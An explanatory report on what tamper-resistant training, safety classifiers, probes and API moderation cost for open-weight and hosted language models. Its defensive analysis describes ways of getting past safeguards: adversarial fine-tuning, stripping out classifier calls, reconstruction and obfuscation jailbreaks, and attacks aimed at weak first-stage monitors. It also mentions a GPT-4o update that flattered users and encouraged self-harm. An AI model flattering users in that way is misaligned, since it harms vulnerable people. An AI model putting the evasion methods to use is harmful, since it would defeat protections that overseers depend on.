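# What tamper-resistant safety training costs for open-weight AI models

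## What are the safeguards, and what counts as their cost?

Tamper-resistant safety training changes a language model's weights so that its safeguards keep working after someone else modifies the model. It matters most for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The training takes computation and expert labour, and it can leave the model worse at harmless tasks. The main alternative is to check requests and answers while the model runs, which takes extra computation for every request.

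A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Its weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine its behaviour, and there are usually billions of them. The model processes text as tokens, which are pieces about the size of a short word. In pretraining, the developer starts from random weights and adjusts them over hundreds of billions of tokens or more, until the model predicts the next token well. Most of the model's knowledge comes from this stage. Fine-tuning is further training, after pretraining, on a much smaller set of examples, for instance to make the model follow instructions. Inference is the ordinary use of the model to produce text, during which the weights stay fixed.

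Users can reach an application programming interface (API) model only through the provider's servers, so the provider controls every request. No single provider controls access to an open-weight model. The host, meaning whoever runs the model, may be a cloud company, an employer or a hobbyist with a good graphics card. For most API models, the developer is also the host.

Tampering means changing a model's weights, or the internal activations it computes while producing an answer, so that its safeguards fail. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a test suite for such attacks, includes both kinds. The most common attack is adversarial fine-tuning, in which the attacker trains the model further on data chosen to restore blocked behaviour or knowledge.

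### The safeguards, in the order in which they act

1. Pretraining data filtering removes documents on a dangerous subject before pretraining begins, so that the model has little chance to pick the subject up.
2. Refusal training fine-tunes the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, until it declines similar requests.
3. Tamper-resistance training adjusts the weights further, so that an attacker needs more fine-tuning to bring back what the developer blocked.
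4. An input filter is a safety classifier (a model that labels text as allowed or not allowed) which checks each request before the main model processes it.
5. An activation monitor applies a probe, a very small classifier, to the main model's internal activations during inference.
6. An output classifier labels the answer, in whole or piece by piece, before it reaches the user.
7. Account-level moderation looks for patterns across one customer's requests and lets the provider restrict or close the account.

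Providers of API models can combine all seven safeguards. Frontier developers with closed weights often combine training interventions, content classifiers and enforcement of their use policies, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). Data filtering, refusal training and tamper-resistance training shape the weights, so their effects are present in every copy of the model. Filters, monitors, output classifiers and moderation run on the provider's servers, and *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) treats such controls as unavailable once the weights are public.

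### Five kinds of cost

| Cost | One-off or recurring | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | One-off for work on the weights; recurring for checks at inference | Developer for training; host for checks |
| Staff and expert data | One-off to build a safeguard; recurring for human review and upkeep | Developer to build; host to operate |
| Delay | One-off for a later release; recurring for slower answers | Developer for the release; user for slow answers |
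| Capability loss | Set once, in the weights, and present at every use | User |
| False refusals | Recurring, with each harmless request that the system declines | User |

The last column shows who bears each cost first, though others may bear it later. A host can pass the price of its classifiers on to its customers, and a developer whose model has become noticeably worse will lose some customers.

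Computation, covered in the next subsection, is the easiest of the five to count. Expert data is harder to price, because the work needs people who know the dangerous subject well enough to decide what falls within it. WMDP is a multiple-choice test of harmless knowledge that stands in for weapons-related knowledge. Its makers put the cost of the datasets and tests at more than $200,000, according to *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). O'Brien and colleagues then used the biology part of that collection, 24,453 papers, to build their own pretraining filter. So expert data can be a one-off cost for the whole field if the first buyer shares it.

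A service that people have to monitor has recurring staff costs. Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, point out that offering a model only through an API means monitoring its use, cutting off abusers and finding considerable resources to keep the service running. Some research groups have no hosting infrastructure, so they cannot offer a model this way, whatever the safeguards would cost.

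Delay can mean a later release or slower answers. A developer that filters its data or hardens its weights may release the model later. The filtering run in *Deep Ignorance*, for example, took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 processors. A runtime check delays each answer if the host holds it back until the check has finished. One such wait is trivial, but repeated waits over a working day may be quite annoying.

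Capability loss is the drop in a model's performance on harmless tasks caused by a safeguard. For example, in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) removed WMDP knowledge from Gemma-2-2B, a small open-weight model, with a method meant to survive fine-tuning. The model's score on MMLU, a general multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects, was 4.88% lower on average. The researchers suspect that they trained too little, since their repair stage used text amounting to only 0.015% of the original pretraining corpus. If they are right, a developer can recover some of the lost capability with more computation, so a low figure for either capability loss or computation means little without the other.

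A safeguard can also preserve a model's present abilities but make it harder to fine-tune. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024), which sets out formal conditions for a successful defence, treats these two effects separately. Its "stability" condition requires unchanged performance on harmless tasks, and its "trainability" condition requires that harmless fine-tuning still work in about the same number of steps. Trainability is optional under these conditions, because a model without it would still resist attack. But it matters a good deal for open-weight models, since being free to adapt a model is much of the reason to download it. According to the paper, a defence that blocks ordinary fine-tuning would push people with no bad intentions to undo it.

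A false refusal is the refusal of a harmless request. Refusal training can cause false refusals, and so can any classifier that screens the model's inputs or outputs. A service with a million harmless requests a day and a false-refusal rate of 0.5% (both numbers invented for illustration) would turn away 5,000 of them. These refusals don't appear on the provider's computing bill, so they are easy to leave out of a cost estimate.

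### Counting computation

The unit here is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. Two rules of thumb cover most of what follows. For a model with P parameters and D training tokens:

- processing one token at inference takes about 2P FLOPs;
- pretraining takes about 6PD FLOPs.

Both estimates come from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). Passing a token through a model with P weights takes about 2P operations, because each weight is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Training adds a backward pass, which computes how to adjust each weight and takes about twice as many operations, or 4P. The total is about 6P operations per training token.

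Take a model with P = 7 billion, pretrained on D = 500 billion tokens:

- pretraining: 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10¹¹) = 2.1 × 10²² FLOPs;
- inference: 2 × (7 × 10⁹) = 1.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOPs per token.

A request and answer totaling 1,000 tokens therefore need about 1.4 × 10¹³ FLOPs. Dividing the training figure by the inference figure per token gives 1.5 trillion tokens, so this model must process three times as many tokens as it was trained on before inference has used as much computation as pretraining. The factor of three holds for any P, because P cancels out. Measuring both in FLOPs makes it possible to calculate a break-even volume, the number of tokens at which a recurring cost adds up to a given one-off cost.

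The rules are approximate. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), an estimate of the emissions from training AI models, uses the factor of 6 but gives the usual range as 5 to 8, which is 1.75 × 10²² to 2.8 × 10²² FLOPs for the example. Real runs can fall outside that range. O'Brien and colleagues trained models close to the example in size, with 6.86 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens, and measured 8.32PD, or 3.14 × 10²² FLOPs. A factor of 6 would have given 2.26 × 10²². They attribute most of the difference to activation checkpointing, a technique that saves memory by repeating part of the forward computation.

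The inference rule also becomes less accurate for long texts, because the 2P figure leaves out the work of relating each token to the tokens before it, which grows with the length of the text. That work equals 2P when the number of tokens in the text is about twelve times the model's width, which is how many numbers represent each token inside the model. At a width of 4,096, common for models of this size, that happens at around 49,000 tokens. The omission hardly matters for a short chat, but it does for an assistant working through many documents.

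### What "resistant" means: the attack budget

Anyone with the weights and enough data and computing power can train a model to do almost anything, so tamper resistance always means resistance up to a stated attack budget. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* distinguishes strong resistance from weak. Let f(t) be the model's harmfulness after t steps of the attacker's training, where each step updates the weights once on one batch of examples, and let φ be the highest harmfulness the defender will accept. Under strong resistance, f(t) never exceeds φ, however large t becomes. Under weak resistance, f(t) eventually exceeds φ, and the defender tries to make this take more steps than the attacker's budget allows.

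Researchers claim only weak resistance for practical safeguards. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) define their attacker as having limited computation, for example 500 steps of fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues state a fine-tuning budget of 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) describes its defence as slowing harmful fine-tuning without preventing it, and shows a clear trade-off between resistance and overall performance.

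Steps are a poor unit for comparing such claims because the amount of text per step varies. Each step in the attacks on the *Deep Ignorance* models used 16 passages of up to 2,048 tokens each, or up to about 33,000 tokens. An attacker who used one passage at a time could run the same number of steps on a sixteenth of the text. Tokens are a better unit, and they can be converted to FLOPs with the 6PD rule. By that rule, full fine-tuning of the 7-billion-parameter example on 300 million tokens takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, roughly 0.06% of its pretraining compute.

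An attack's cost to the attacker is ultimately measured in money, and compute is only part of it. Henderson and colleagues separate the attacker's compute costs from the attacker's data costs. A defence has to make training slower when suitable text is plentiful, but it can work by making the model need more examples when that text is scarce. An attack that uses few FLOPs may still be expensive if someone has to write or collect the expert text.

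A budget that counts only the successful run, and not the failed attempts, understates what a real attacker spends. Hossain and colleagues ran 40 trials for each pairing of attack and model, varying settings such as the learning rate, and kept the most harmful result that left the model's general ability largely intact. A defender who tries only a few settings is likely to overstate the model's resistance. This error seems to be common. Hossain and colleagues cite a review in which defence papers often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while outside testers found that the best methods withstood several hundred.

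Tamirisa and colleagues limit the attacker's compute budget by assuming that no attacker will spend a significant fraction of the pretraining computation, because at that point the attacker could train a model without any safeguards. Henderson and colleagues also use training from scratch as a comparison. They measure how much computation the release saves the attacker by taking the computation needed to teach the harmful task to a model with random weights and subtracting the computation needed to teach it to the released model. An ideal defence brings this difference to zero or below.

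A developer could remove all dangerous knowledge from a model by overwriting every weight with random noise, and an attacker would then have to start from scratch. Tamirisa and colleagues mention this case to show why tamper resistance is not enough by itself. The overwritten model would be useless, and on a test with four options per question it would score about 25%, the same as guessing. A claim of tamper resistance should therefore state both the attack budget and the model's remaining capability.

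Real methods can lie partway along that road. Lee and colleagues first train a model to suppress the unwanted ability, then damage it by mixing its weights with noise:

θ(damaged) = (1 − α) θ(suppressed) + αβN

Here θ is the model's weights, N is random noise, β sets the strength of the noise, and α sets how much of the old weights the noise replaces. Setting α to 0 leaves the model unchanged, while setting both α and β to 1 returns it to random weights. The researchers then repair the damaged copy by training it to reproduce the suppressed model's outputs. In their small test models, a higher α made the unwanted ability slower to return under attack but required proportionally more computation for the repair.

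## Why can only safeguards in the weights survive open release?

When someone asks a language model behind an API how to make a toxin, the provider can read the request, block it or trace it to a customer. If the model runs on the user's own computer, the user controls every point where those checks could happen, and the developer can influence the answer only through what training left in the weights.

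### One request, two paths

Before accepting any requests, an API provider can ask new customers to prove who they are, known as a "know your customer" check, and can refuse to open an account. When the request about the toxin comes in, the provider's server logs it under that customer's name and counts it towards a rate limit, a cap on how many requests a customer may send in a given period. The request then goes through the input filter, the main model with its refusal training and activation monitor, and the output classifier, and the provider can stop a harmful answer at any of these stages. Even if a harmful answer gets out, staff can compare the logged request with the customer's earlier ones and close the account.

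A user can instead send the same request to a downloaded copy. The smaller of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models is a 12.8 GiB file and runs on a computer with 16 GB of memory, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Once the file is on the machine, the user doesn't need OpenAI's servers or an internet connection.

| Point on the path | API service | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
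| Before the request | Provider can check identity and refuse an account | User needs no account to run the model |
| Arrival | Provider logs the request and limits the rate | Any log stays on the user's machine |
| Input filter | Provider runs it on every request | User decides whether to install one |
| Main model | Provider keeps the weights private and fixed | User has the weights and can change them |
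| Activations | Provider can attach a probe | User can leave the probe out, or alter the activations |
| Output classifier | Provider can withhold the answer | User sees everything |
| Afterwards | Provider can investigate, ban, patch or withdraw | Developer doesn't know that the request happened |

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), which argues against releasing the most capable models openly, lists similar controls and concludes that the developer loses all of them over every downloaded copy. The user can also combine the model with others, connect it to tools or pass it on, all without the developer's knowledge.

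Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company, which takes the provider's place in the table and can run every check. Its ordinary customers may therefore get much the same protection as on a closed service. But someone with bad intentions can run the model on a private computer instead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) expects that many users will lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards, and is concerned with highly motivated attackers. The amount of protection against those attackers depends on the easiest path available to them.

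Serving a model through an API does not fully protect it either. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which proposes safeguards for open release, points out that even heavily protected closed models remain vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. Attackers may also study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. But an API provider can at least notice an attack and respond to it.

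### Three stages of defence against fine-tuning

Some providers keep their weights private but let customers fine-tune the model. The customer uploads examples, the provider trains a copy on them, and the customer uses the result through the API. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) surveys the research on this arrangement. In its threat model, the customer controls only the uploaded data. The provider chooses the training algorithm and its settings, and can filter the data first.

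Hossain and colleagues group defences against tampering by when they act, following that survey:

- Alignment-stage defences change the model before anyone else trains it. For example, the developer can simulate an attacker's fine-tuning and train the model to withstand it.
- Fine-tuning-stage defences change the later training run. *SafeTuneBed* (2025), an earlier version of TamperBench, gives examples such as filtering the uploaded data, mixing in safety examples and freezing some of the model's layers.
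- Post-tuning defences repair a model after the run, by training it to refuse again or by editing selected weights.

A fine-tuning-stage defence works only if whoever runs the training includes it. An API provider can do so because it runs the training itself, but an attacker who has downloaded the weights will leave the defence out. Post-tuning defences fail for a similar reason, because someone has to repair the model before anyone uses it, and the attacker has no reason to hand it over for repair. Hossain and colleagues conclude that only alignment-stage defences remain relevant to both API and open-weight models. Pretraining data filtering, which Huang and colleagues treat as a separate, earlier stage, also remains relevant to both because the developer finishes it before release.

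Safeguards at the later stages are still useful on open weights when the user wants them. For example, a hospital that fine-tunes a downloaded model on its own records might damage the refusal training by accident, and it could mix in safety examples to prevent this.

The stages also differ in who does the work and how often. An alignment-stage defence is applied once, while a post-tuning repair is needed after every fine-tuning job. Huang and colleagues report that providers usually don't repeat the full safety training after each job, because it takes too much computation and may undo some of the customisation the customer wanted.

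Readers of a tamper-resistance paper should therefore check which attacker it assumes. *Antibody* (2026), which proposes a defence for the API setting, notes that some earlier methods work only under certain fine-tuning settings. That may be acceptable when the provider chooses the settings, but an attacker with the weights can try different learning rates (how far each training step moves the weights) until one breaks the defence.

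### Safety classifiers published beside the model

Developers of open models can also publish a safety classifier for others to run. Llama Guard, which Meta released in 2023, labels both requests and answers. The version described in *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) sorts harmful ones into 14 hazard categories. OpenAI's later gpt-oss-safeguard reads a policy that the host writes into the prompt, so a school could write strict rules and a chemistry department looser ones without retraining anything. In that paper's jailbreak tests, gpt-oss-safeguard did better than Llama Guard. Other published classifiers include Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, IBM's Granite Guardian and Nvidia's NemoGuard.

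These classifiers are useful to a host that wants them. OpenAI warns in its model card that some businesses will have to add their own safeguards to match the protections around its API models, and a ready-made classifier saves them much of that work.

A host who doesn't want to run the classifier can leave it out. In a typical set-up, the host's code sends the request to the classifier, reads the label, and calls the main model only if the label is "allowed". Deleting the first two steps doesn't make the main model any less capable. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) makes this point about filters in general, which it describes as extra processes attached to the code that runs the model. According to the paper, adding a dangerous capability by fine-tuning is harder, because the attacker needs a suitable dataset, computing power and some expertise.

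Even well-meaning users may not run a separate safeguard model. According to *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (2026), gpt-oss-safeguard comes in versions with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. The smaller version is about as large as the smaller gpt-oss model, so a hobbyist would need roughly twice as much memory to keep both loaded.

### Why being in the weights is not enough

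An attacker has to do some work to remove a safeguard from the weights, but sometimes very little. Hossain and colleagues found at least one effective attack on each of the 21 open-weight models they tested, including five with added defences. The amount of work seems to depend on whether safety training removed the dangerous knowledge or only suppressed it.

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied this question in small models whose abilities they could control. In one experiment, they pretrained a model to count how often a letter, such as "a", appeared in a string, then fine-tuned it to count "b"s on data that often had exactly one more "b" than "a". A model could do well on this data by still counting the "a"s and adding one, and the evidence suggests that some models did something like this. When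 the researchers deleted just 5 to 15 neurons (single units of the network) from such a model, it could count "a"s again.

The researchers call the thin layer of new computation a "wrapper". If refusal training works the same way, the dangerous knowledge is still in the model, and training has only added a small step that turns certain requests into refusals. An attacker then only has to remove that step, without teaching the model any biology. The wrapper was clearest when fine-tuning used a low learning rate and the model had seen few examples of the new task in pretraining. In some other conditions, fine-tuning changed more of the underlying computation.

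Counting letters is a long way from refusing to help with weapons, so Jain and colleagues also tried models that write short children's stories. They trained models to write stories with plot twists, fine-tuned them in six different ways to stop, and then trained them to write twists again. For comparison, they gave the same final training to a model whose pretraining data had contained no twists. Two of the suppressed models started level with this comparison model, and they give the fairest test:

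| Share of stories with a twist | Before retraining | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, then suppressed (first model) | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Learned, then suppressed (second model) | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Never in the pretraining data | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The suppressed models recovered faster, as the wrapper account predicts. However, the model trained without any twists caught up by step 3,000, so leaving them out delayed the attack but didn't stop it. Nearly all the percentages in the full results are multiples of one-sixteenth, so each probably comes from about 16 stories, and some of the differences may be noise.

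*Deep Ignorance* makes the same comparison at a more realistic scale. Its filtered models withstood more than ten times as much adversarial fine-tuning as models that had learned the dangerous biology and then had it suppressed. O'Brien and colleagues think this may be because it is hard to change a model's internal knowledge deeply with training after pretraining.

Filtering training data has limits even before anyone tampers with the weights. The filtered models could still answer biology questions when the prompt contained a passage with the answer, so a user with the right papers can supply what the developer left out. Filtering also seems to work poorly against behavioural tendencies, such as producing toxic text. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because such behaviour doesn't depend on precise facts from a small set of documents.

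### A release is permanent

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. It restored the earlier version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. In August, OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which soon had more than 3 million downloads a month on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* contrasts the two cases. If someone found a similar fault in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI could publish a corrected version, but it couldn't replace or disable the copies people already had. OpenAI wrote in the model card that it can neither add safeguards nor revoke access after release.

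A released safeguard has to withstand attacks that nobody has invented yet. The weights in a downloaded file don't change, so old attacks keep working, and the number of training steps needed by the most efficient published attack can fall over time but never rise. Suppose breaking a safeguard takes 10,000 steps at release, and two years later someone publishes a method that takes 500 (both numbers are invented for illustration). From then on, an attacker needs at most 500 steps to break the safeguard on any copy. An API provider that learned of a new attack on its filters could retrain them to make attacks harder again.

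But the safeguard only has to last as long as the model is worth attacking, which may not be very long if better open models keep appearing. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) put the gap between open-weight models and the leading closed ones at less than a year.

OpenAI made a related argument before it released gpt-oss-120b. It fine-tuned the model adversarially to see how dangerous an attacker could make it in biology. OpenAI reports that the tampered model stayed below the company's threshold for "High" capability, and that on most of the evaluations at least one existing open model came close to its score without any tampering. Releasing the model would therefore add little to what attackers already had. This is a reasonable way to judge a single release, but it becomes weaker when every developer relies on it, because each new model then becomes part of the baseline for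 the next.

### Which controls outside the model still work?

Some controls outside the weights do survive release, but none of them checks a request on a private machine.

Hosting platforms can delete models that break their rules, which stops people from finding them on the site but doesn't remove copies already downloaded or shared elsewhere. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that users have fine-tuned thousands of text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and that platforms such as Hugging Face can struggle to find the ones that break their rules. Researchers can sometimes tell from a model's weights which earlier model it came from, and this would help platforms find them. Testing one pair of models takes little compute, but mapping a whole platform with current methods would take millions of comparisons.

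Licences work on people and companies with something to lose. OpenAI released the gpt-oss models under the Apache 2.0 licence, along with a usage policy. A licence could require every host to run a safety classifier, and an established company would probably comply. But an anonymous user may ignore that requirement, and someone planning a serious crime is unlikely to worry about breach of contract.

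Enforcing a licence also requires evidence of which model someone used, which a watermark (a hidden signal in a model's outputs or weights) can help provide. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which argues that restricting access may itself harm safety, says watermarks can't prevent misuse but do make users less anonymous. However, current watermarks in generated text can become undetectable after ordinary changes to the model, such as fine-tuning it or storing its weights at lower precision to save memory.

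In a staged release, the developer offers the model to a small group or through an API before publishing the weights. This lets the developer find unexpected uses while it can still fix them. Staging doesn't help with problems that first appear after the weights are published.

In split deployment, a developer releases some of the model's layers and keeps the rest on its own server, so the user's copy can't run alone. But the two parts have to communicate for every token, which slows the answers, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing layers, quite easily if they are a small part of the model. Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, could in theory keep the weights secret on the user's machine, but existing tools can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, and the smaller gpt-oss model has 20.9 billion. A model that users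 can't run independently also isn't open-weight in the usual sense.

Protective measures in society act on the harm, whichever model the attacker used. A company that makes DNA to order can screen its orders for dangerous sequences, and a software maker can fix a flaw before anyone exploits it. O'Brien and colleagues argue that open-weight models may need protection beyond safeguards in the model, because the risk depends partly on the resources and goals of people whom the developer doesn't control. Societal measures work best when an attacker has to buy something, or when the target is a system that someone can repair. They are less suited to synthetic child sexual abuse material, which a user can make on one computer without ordering materials or breaking into any system. Modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making it, according to *Open Technical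 Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*.

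## What do filters, monitors and API moderation cost to run?

An API provider can check every request, but it has to pay for each check. Published figures for the extra computation range from about 1% to about 24% of the cost of running the main model. Much of the difference depends on how much text the provider's most expensive classifier has to read. These percentages exclude the cost of staff, bug bounties and retraining.

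### Two classifiers on every exchange

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published the most detailed costs. Its paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a pair of classifiers that protect a chatbot against universal jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that each work on most questions in a dangerous field. A novice could use one to get help with every step of a long technical process.

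The "constitution" is a plain-language list of what the chatbot may and may not discuss. Anthropic used language models to write harmful and harmless conversations based on this list, varied them with translations, paraphrases and known jailbreaks, and fine-tuned two classifiers on the results.

The input classifier is a language model that reads the whole request inside a fixed template and predicts a single token, which serves as the label. Because users expect to see the answer as the main model writes it, the output classifier estimates after each new token how likely the full answer is to be harmful. The service stops the answer if this estimate passes a threshold. The classifier stores its intermediate results so it doesn't have to reread the answer each time.

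The service can't take back words the user has already seen, so the output classifier has to react early. Sharma and colleagues tested this on 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts. The system blocked 96.7% of them, but in 1.17% of the attempts it stopped the answer only after harmful content had got through.

In the main cost estimate, both classifiers were versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, and protected the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They added 23.7% to inference costs. On 5,000 real conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. In automated tests, they cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%.

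The 23.7% is an estimate in money. Sharma and colleagues took 1,000 real exchanges, which averaged 19,323 input tokens and 607 output tokens, and applied Anthropic's API prices to every token that each model would read or write. Those prices cover more than computation, so they are an imperfect substitute for FLOPs. As a simple check, the 2P rule puts the extra computation, as a fraction of the main model's, at roughly the classifier's parameter count divided by the main model's, because the two classifiers together read each token once, as the main model does. A large classifier would therefore add a lot of computation relative to that of a small main model.

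The refusal figure also depends on how much the classifiers cover. The 0.38 points are for classifiers that screened only for chemical weapons. When Anthropic used the same improved method with a broader constitution covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the system wrongly refused about 1.74% of real traffic. An earlier prototype, which used Sonnet-sized classifiers with strict thresholds, refused about 44%.

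### Reusing the main model's work

A separate classifier has to process the text from scratch, repeating much of the work the main model has already done. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways to reuse that work.

The first is a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the main model's activations by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score. The best probes performed about as well as separate classifiers that cost 2% to 9% as much as the main model, while the researchers put the probe's cost at 0.1%.

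The second is a retrained copy of the main model's last layer. The copy takes the activations from the layer before it and produces a label, while the original last layer still produces the answer. This adds one layer's worth of computation, an increase the researchers estimate at 4.25%. It detected harmful requests slightly better than a separate classifier that adds about 25%.

Both the 0.1% and the 4.25% are illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the model's architecture confidential for commercial reasons. They are probably about the right size, though, since one layer is a small part of a large model and a probe is much smaller still. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example for Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google. A probe on all its layers needs about 377,000 FLOPs per token. Gemma 3 4B, which could serve as a small separate classifier,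 needs about 8 billion, about 21,000 times as many.

The 2025 comparison has a serious limitation, which the paper acknowledges. Some of the test attacks came from people who had been trying to beat other classifiers, but nobody had tried to beat the probes. Someone who knew about a probe might find prompts that fool it.

A provider can also combine a cheap monitor with an expensive one in a cascade. The first stage checks everything and passes on only what looks suspicious. The average cost per exchange is then:

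average cost = first-stage cost + share escalated × second-stage cost

Suppose a probe that costs 0.1% as much to run as the main model checks all traffic and escalates 5% of it to a classifier that costs as much to run as the main model. Monitoring then adds an average of 0.1% + 0.05 × 100% = 5.1% to the cost of running the main model, nearly all of it from the classifier. A better probe therefore saves money mainly by escalating fewer harmless exchanges. In the 2025 tests, cascades like this cost less than a tenth as much as running the large classifier on everything, and did not perform much worse.

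If the first classifier in a cascade misses a harmful request, the second never checks it. A cascade can therefore perform very well on a fixed set of test prompts and still be easy to beat for an attacker who targets the weaker first classifier.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic published its second generation of classifiers, Constitutional Classifiers++, in January 2026. By then its testers had found two kinds of attack that worked against the first generation. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters pieces of a harmful question through harmless text, such as a long computer program, and asks the model to assemble and answer it. In an obfuscation attack, the user gets the model to disguise its answer, for example by calling chemicals "food flavorings". The output classifier checks only the answer, so it may classify the text as a harmless recipe.

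Anthropic changed the system in three steps:

1. An exchange classifier reads the answer together with the request, which makes disguises easier to spot. It replaced the separate input and output classifiers. This cost 50% more than the previous design, because a Haiku-sized model now had to read the answers too, where a smaller model had done so before.
2. A two-stage cascade puts a classifier about a third of the size in front of the main classifier. The small one reads everything and escalates about 10% of traffic.
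3. A linear probe replaces the small classifier as the first stage and escalates about 5.5% of traffic. For these exchanges, the system combines the scores of the probe and the second-stage classifier, with weights of 0.55 and 0.45.

Combining the two scores helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. In tests on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, the pair did better than either alone, and better than two separate classifiers together.

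Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compare the systems in a table. A "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that got answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's on more than five of eight test questions.

| System | Relative cost of the safeguard | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack queries | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
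| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The paper's headline claim is a 40-fold reduction in computation relative to the exchange classifier (150 ÷ 3.5 is about 43), an intermediate design that needed the most computation of the four. Compared with the previous generation, the reduction is about 29-fold.

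The 3.5 in the table is 3.5% of the previous safeguard's cost, which was a fraction of the cost of running the main model. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, puts the final system's overhead at roughly 1% if applied to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. This is consistent with the earlier estimate, since 3.5% of 23.7% is about 0.8%, but the match is only approximate because the two figures are for different main models.

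#### Checking the cascade arithmetic

The table and the escalation rates can be checked against each other. In the two-stage cascade, the first stage accounts for about 77% of the total cost of 27.8, or 21.4. The remaining 6.4 pays for running the second stage on about 10% of traffic, so running it on everything would cost about 64. In the final system the probe costs almost nothing, and the formula gives:

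0 + 0.055 × 64 = 3.5

This agrees with the table. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues also say that updating the second-stage classifier cut its cost to a third of the exchange classifier's. That would make its cost 50 and bring the final total to about 2.8, a small difference compared with the overall saving.

According to the formula, replacing the exchange classifier with the updated one cut the cost from 150 to about 64. The cascade then cut it to 3.5 by using the updated classifier on only 5.5% of traffic.

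The 1% figure doesn't apply to a small model. The 7-billion-parameter model from the first section needs 1.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOPs per token. A 4-billion-parameter second-stage classifier would add 8 × 10⁹ FLOPs per token, or 57%, if it ran on every token. If a probe escalates 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, the average overhead falls to 4.4 × 10⁸ FLOPs per token, or about 3%.

#### Refusals and red-teaming

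Anthropic ran the final system in shadow mode, recording its decisions without acting on them, on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 2025. The system would have refused 0.05% of queries, which Anthropic describes as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. But the previous-generation system in the table refused only 0.073%, and the two intermediate systems refused less than the final one. So most of the improvement since 2025 seems to come from changes in training and calibration that Anthropic made before adding the probe.

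Anthropic also paid red-teamers to attack the final system. They made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover. Nobody found a universal jailbreak that got the system to answer all eight questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model.

One vulnerability is too few to establish a precise rate. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and there would be one or none about 12% of the time (treating the attempts as independent). So this is fairly good evidence that the final system is at least as robust as its predecessor, but weak evidence that it is almost four times as robust. Paid volunteers may also miss what a more determined attacker would find. No one in the two-stage cascade's bounty programme found a jailbreak that matched an unprotected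 model on all the questions, but experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, with considerable effort and automated tools.

### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's published figure is much higher than 1%. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes Safety Reasoner, an internal model that, like gpt-oss-safeguard, checks content against a written policy. In some recent launches, safety reasoning took up to 16% of total compute. If that total includes the safety reasoning itself, a 16% share adds 19% to the compute used for everything else (16 ÷ 84).

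The 16% is the top of a range, and OpenAI gives no average. The figure also covers different work from Anthropic's 1%. Safety Reasoner writes out its reasoning before it decides, so it generates many tokens, while an ordinary classifier produces a single label. OpenAI uses it on images and video as well as text. OpenAI often starts a launch with stricter policies and more computation, then adjusts both as it learns about the risks, so the highest share may be temporary.

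OpenAI uses a cascade too. In areas such as biology and self-harm, small classifiers first flag any content on the subject, and Safety Reasoner then examines it. Because these classifiers filter by subject, they also escalate harmless biology homework, whereas Anthropic trains its first stage to look specifically for harmful exchanges.

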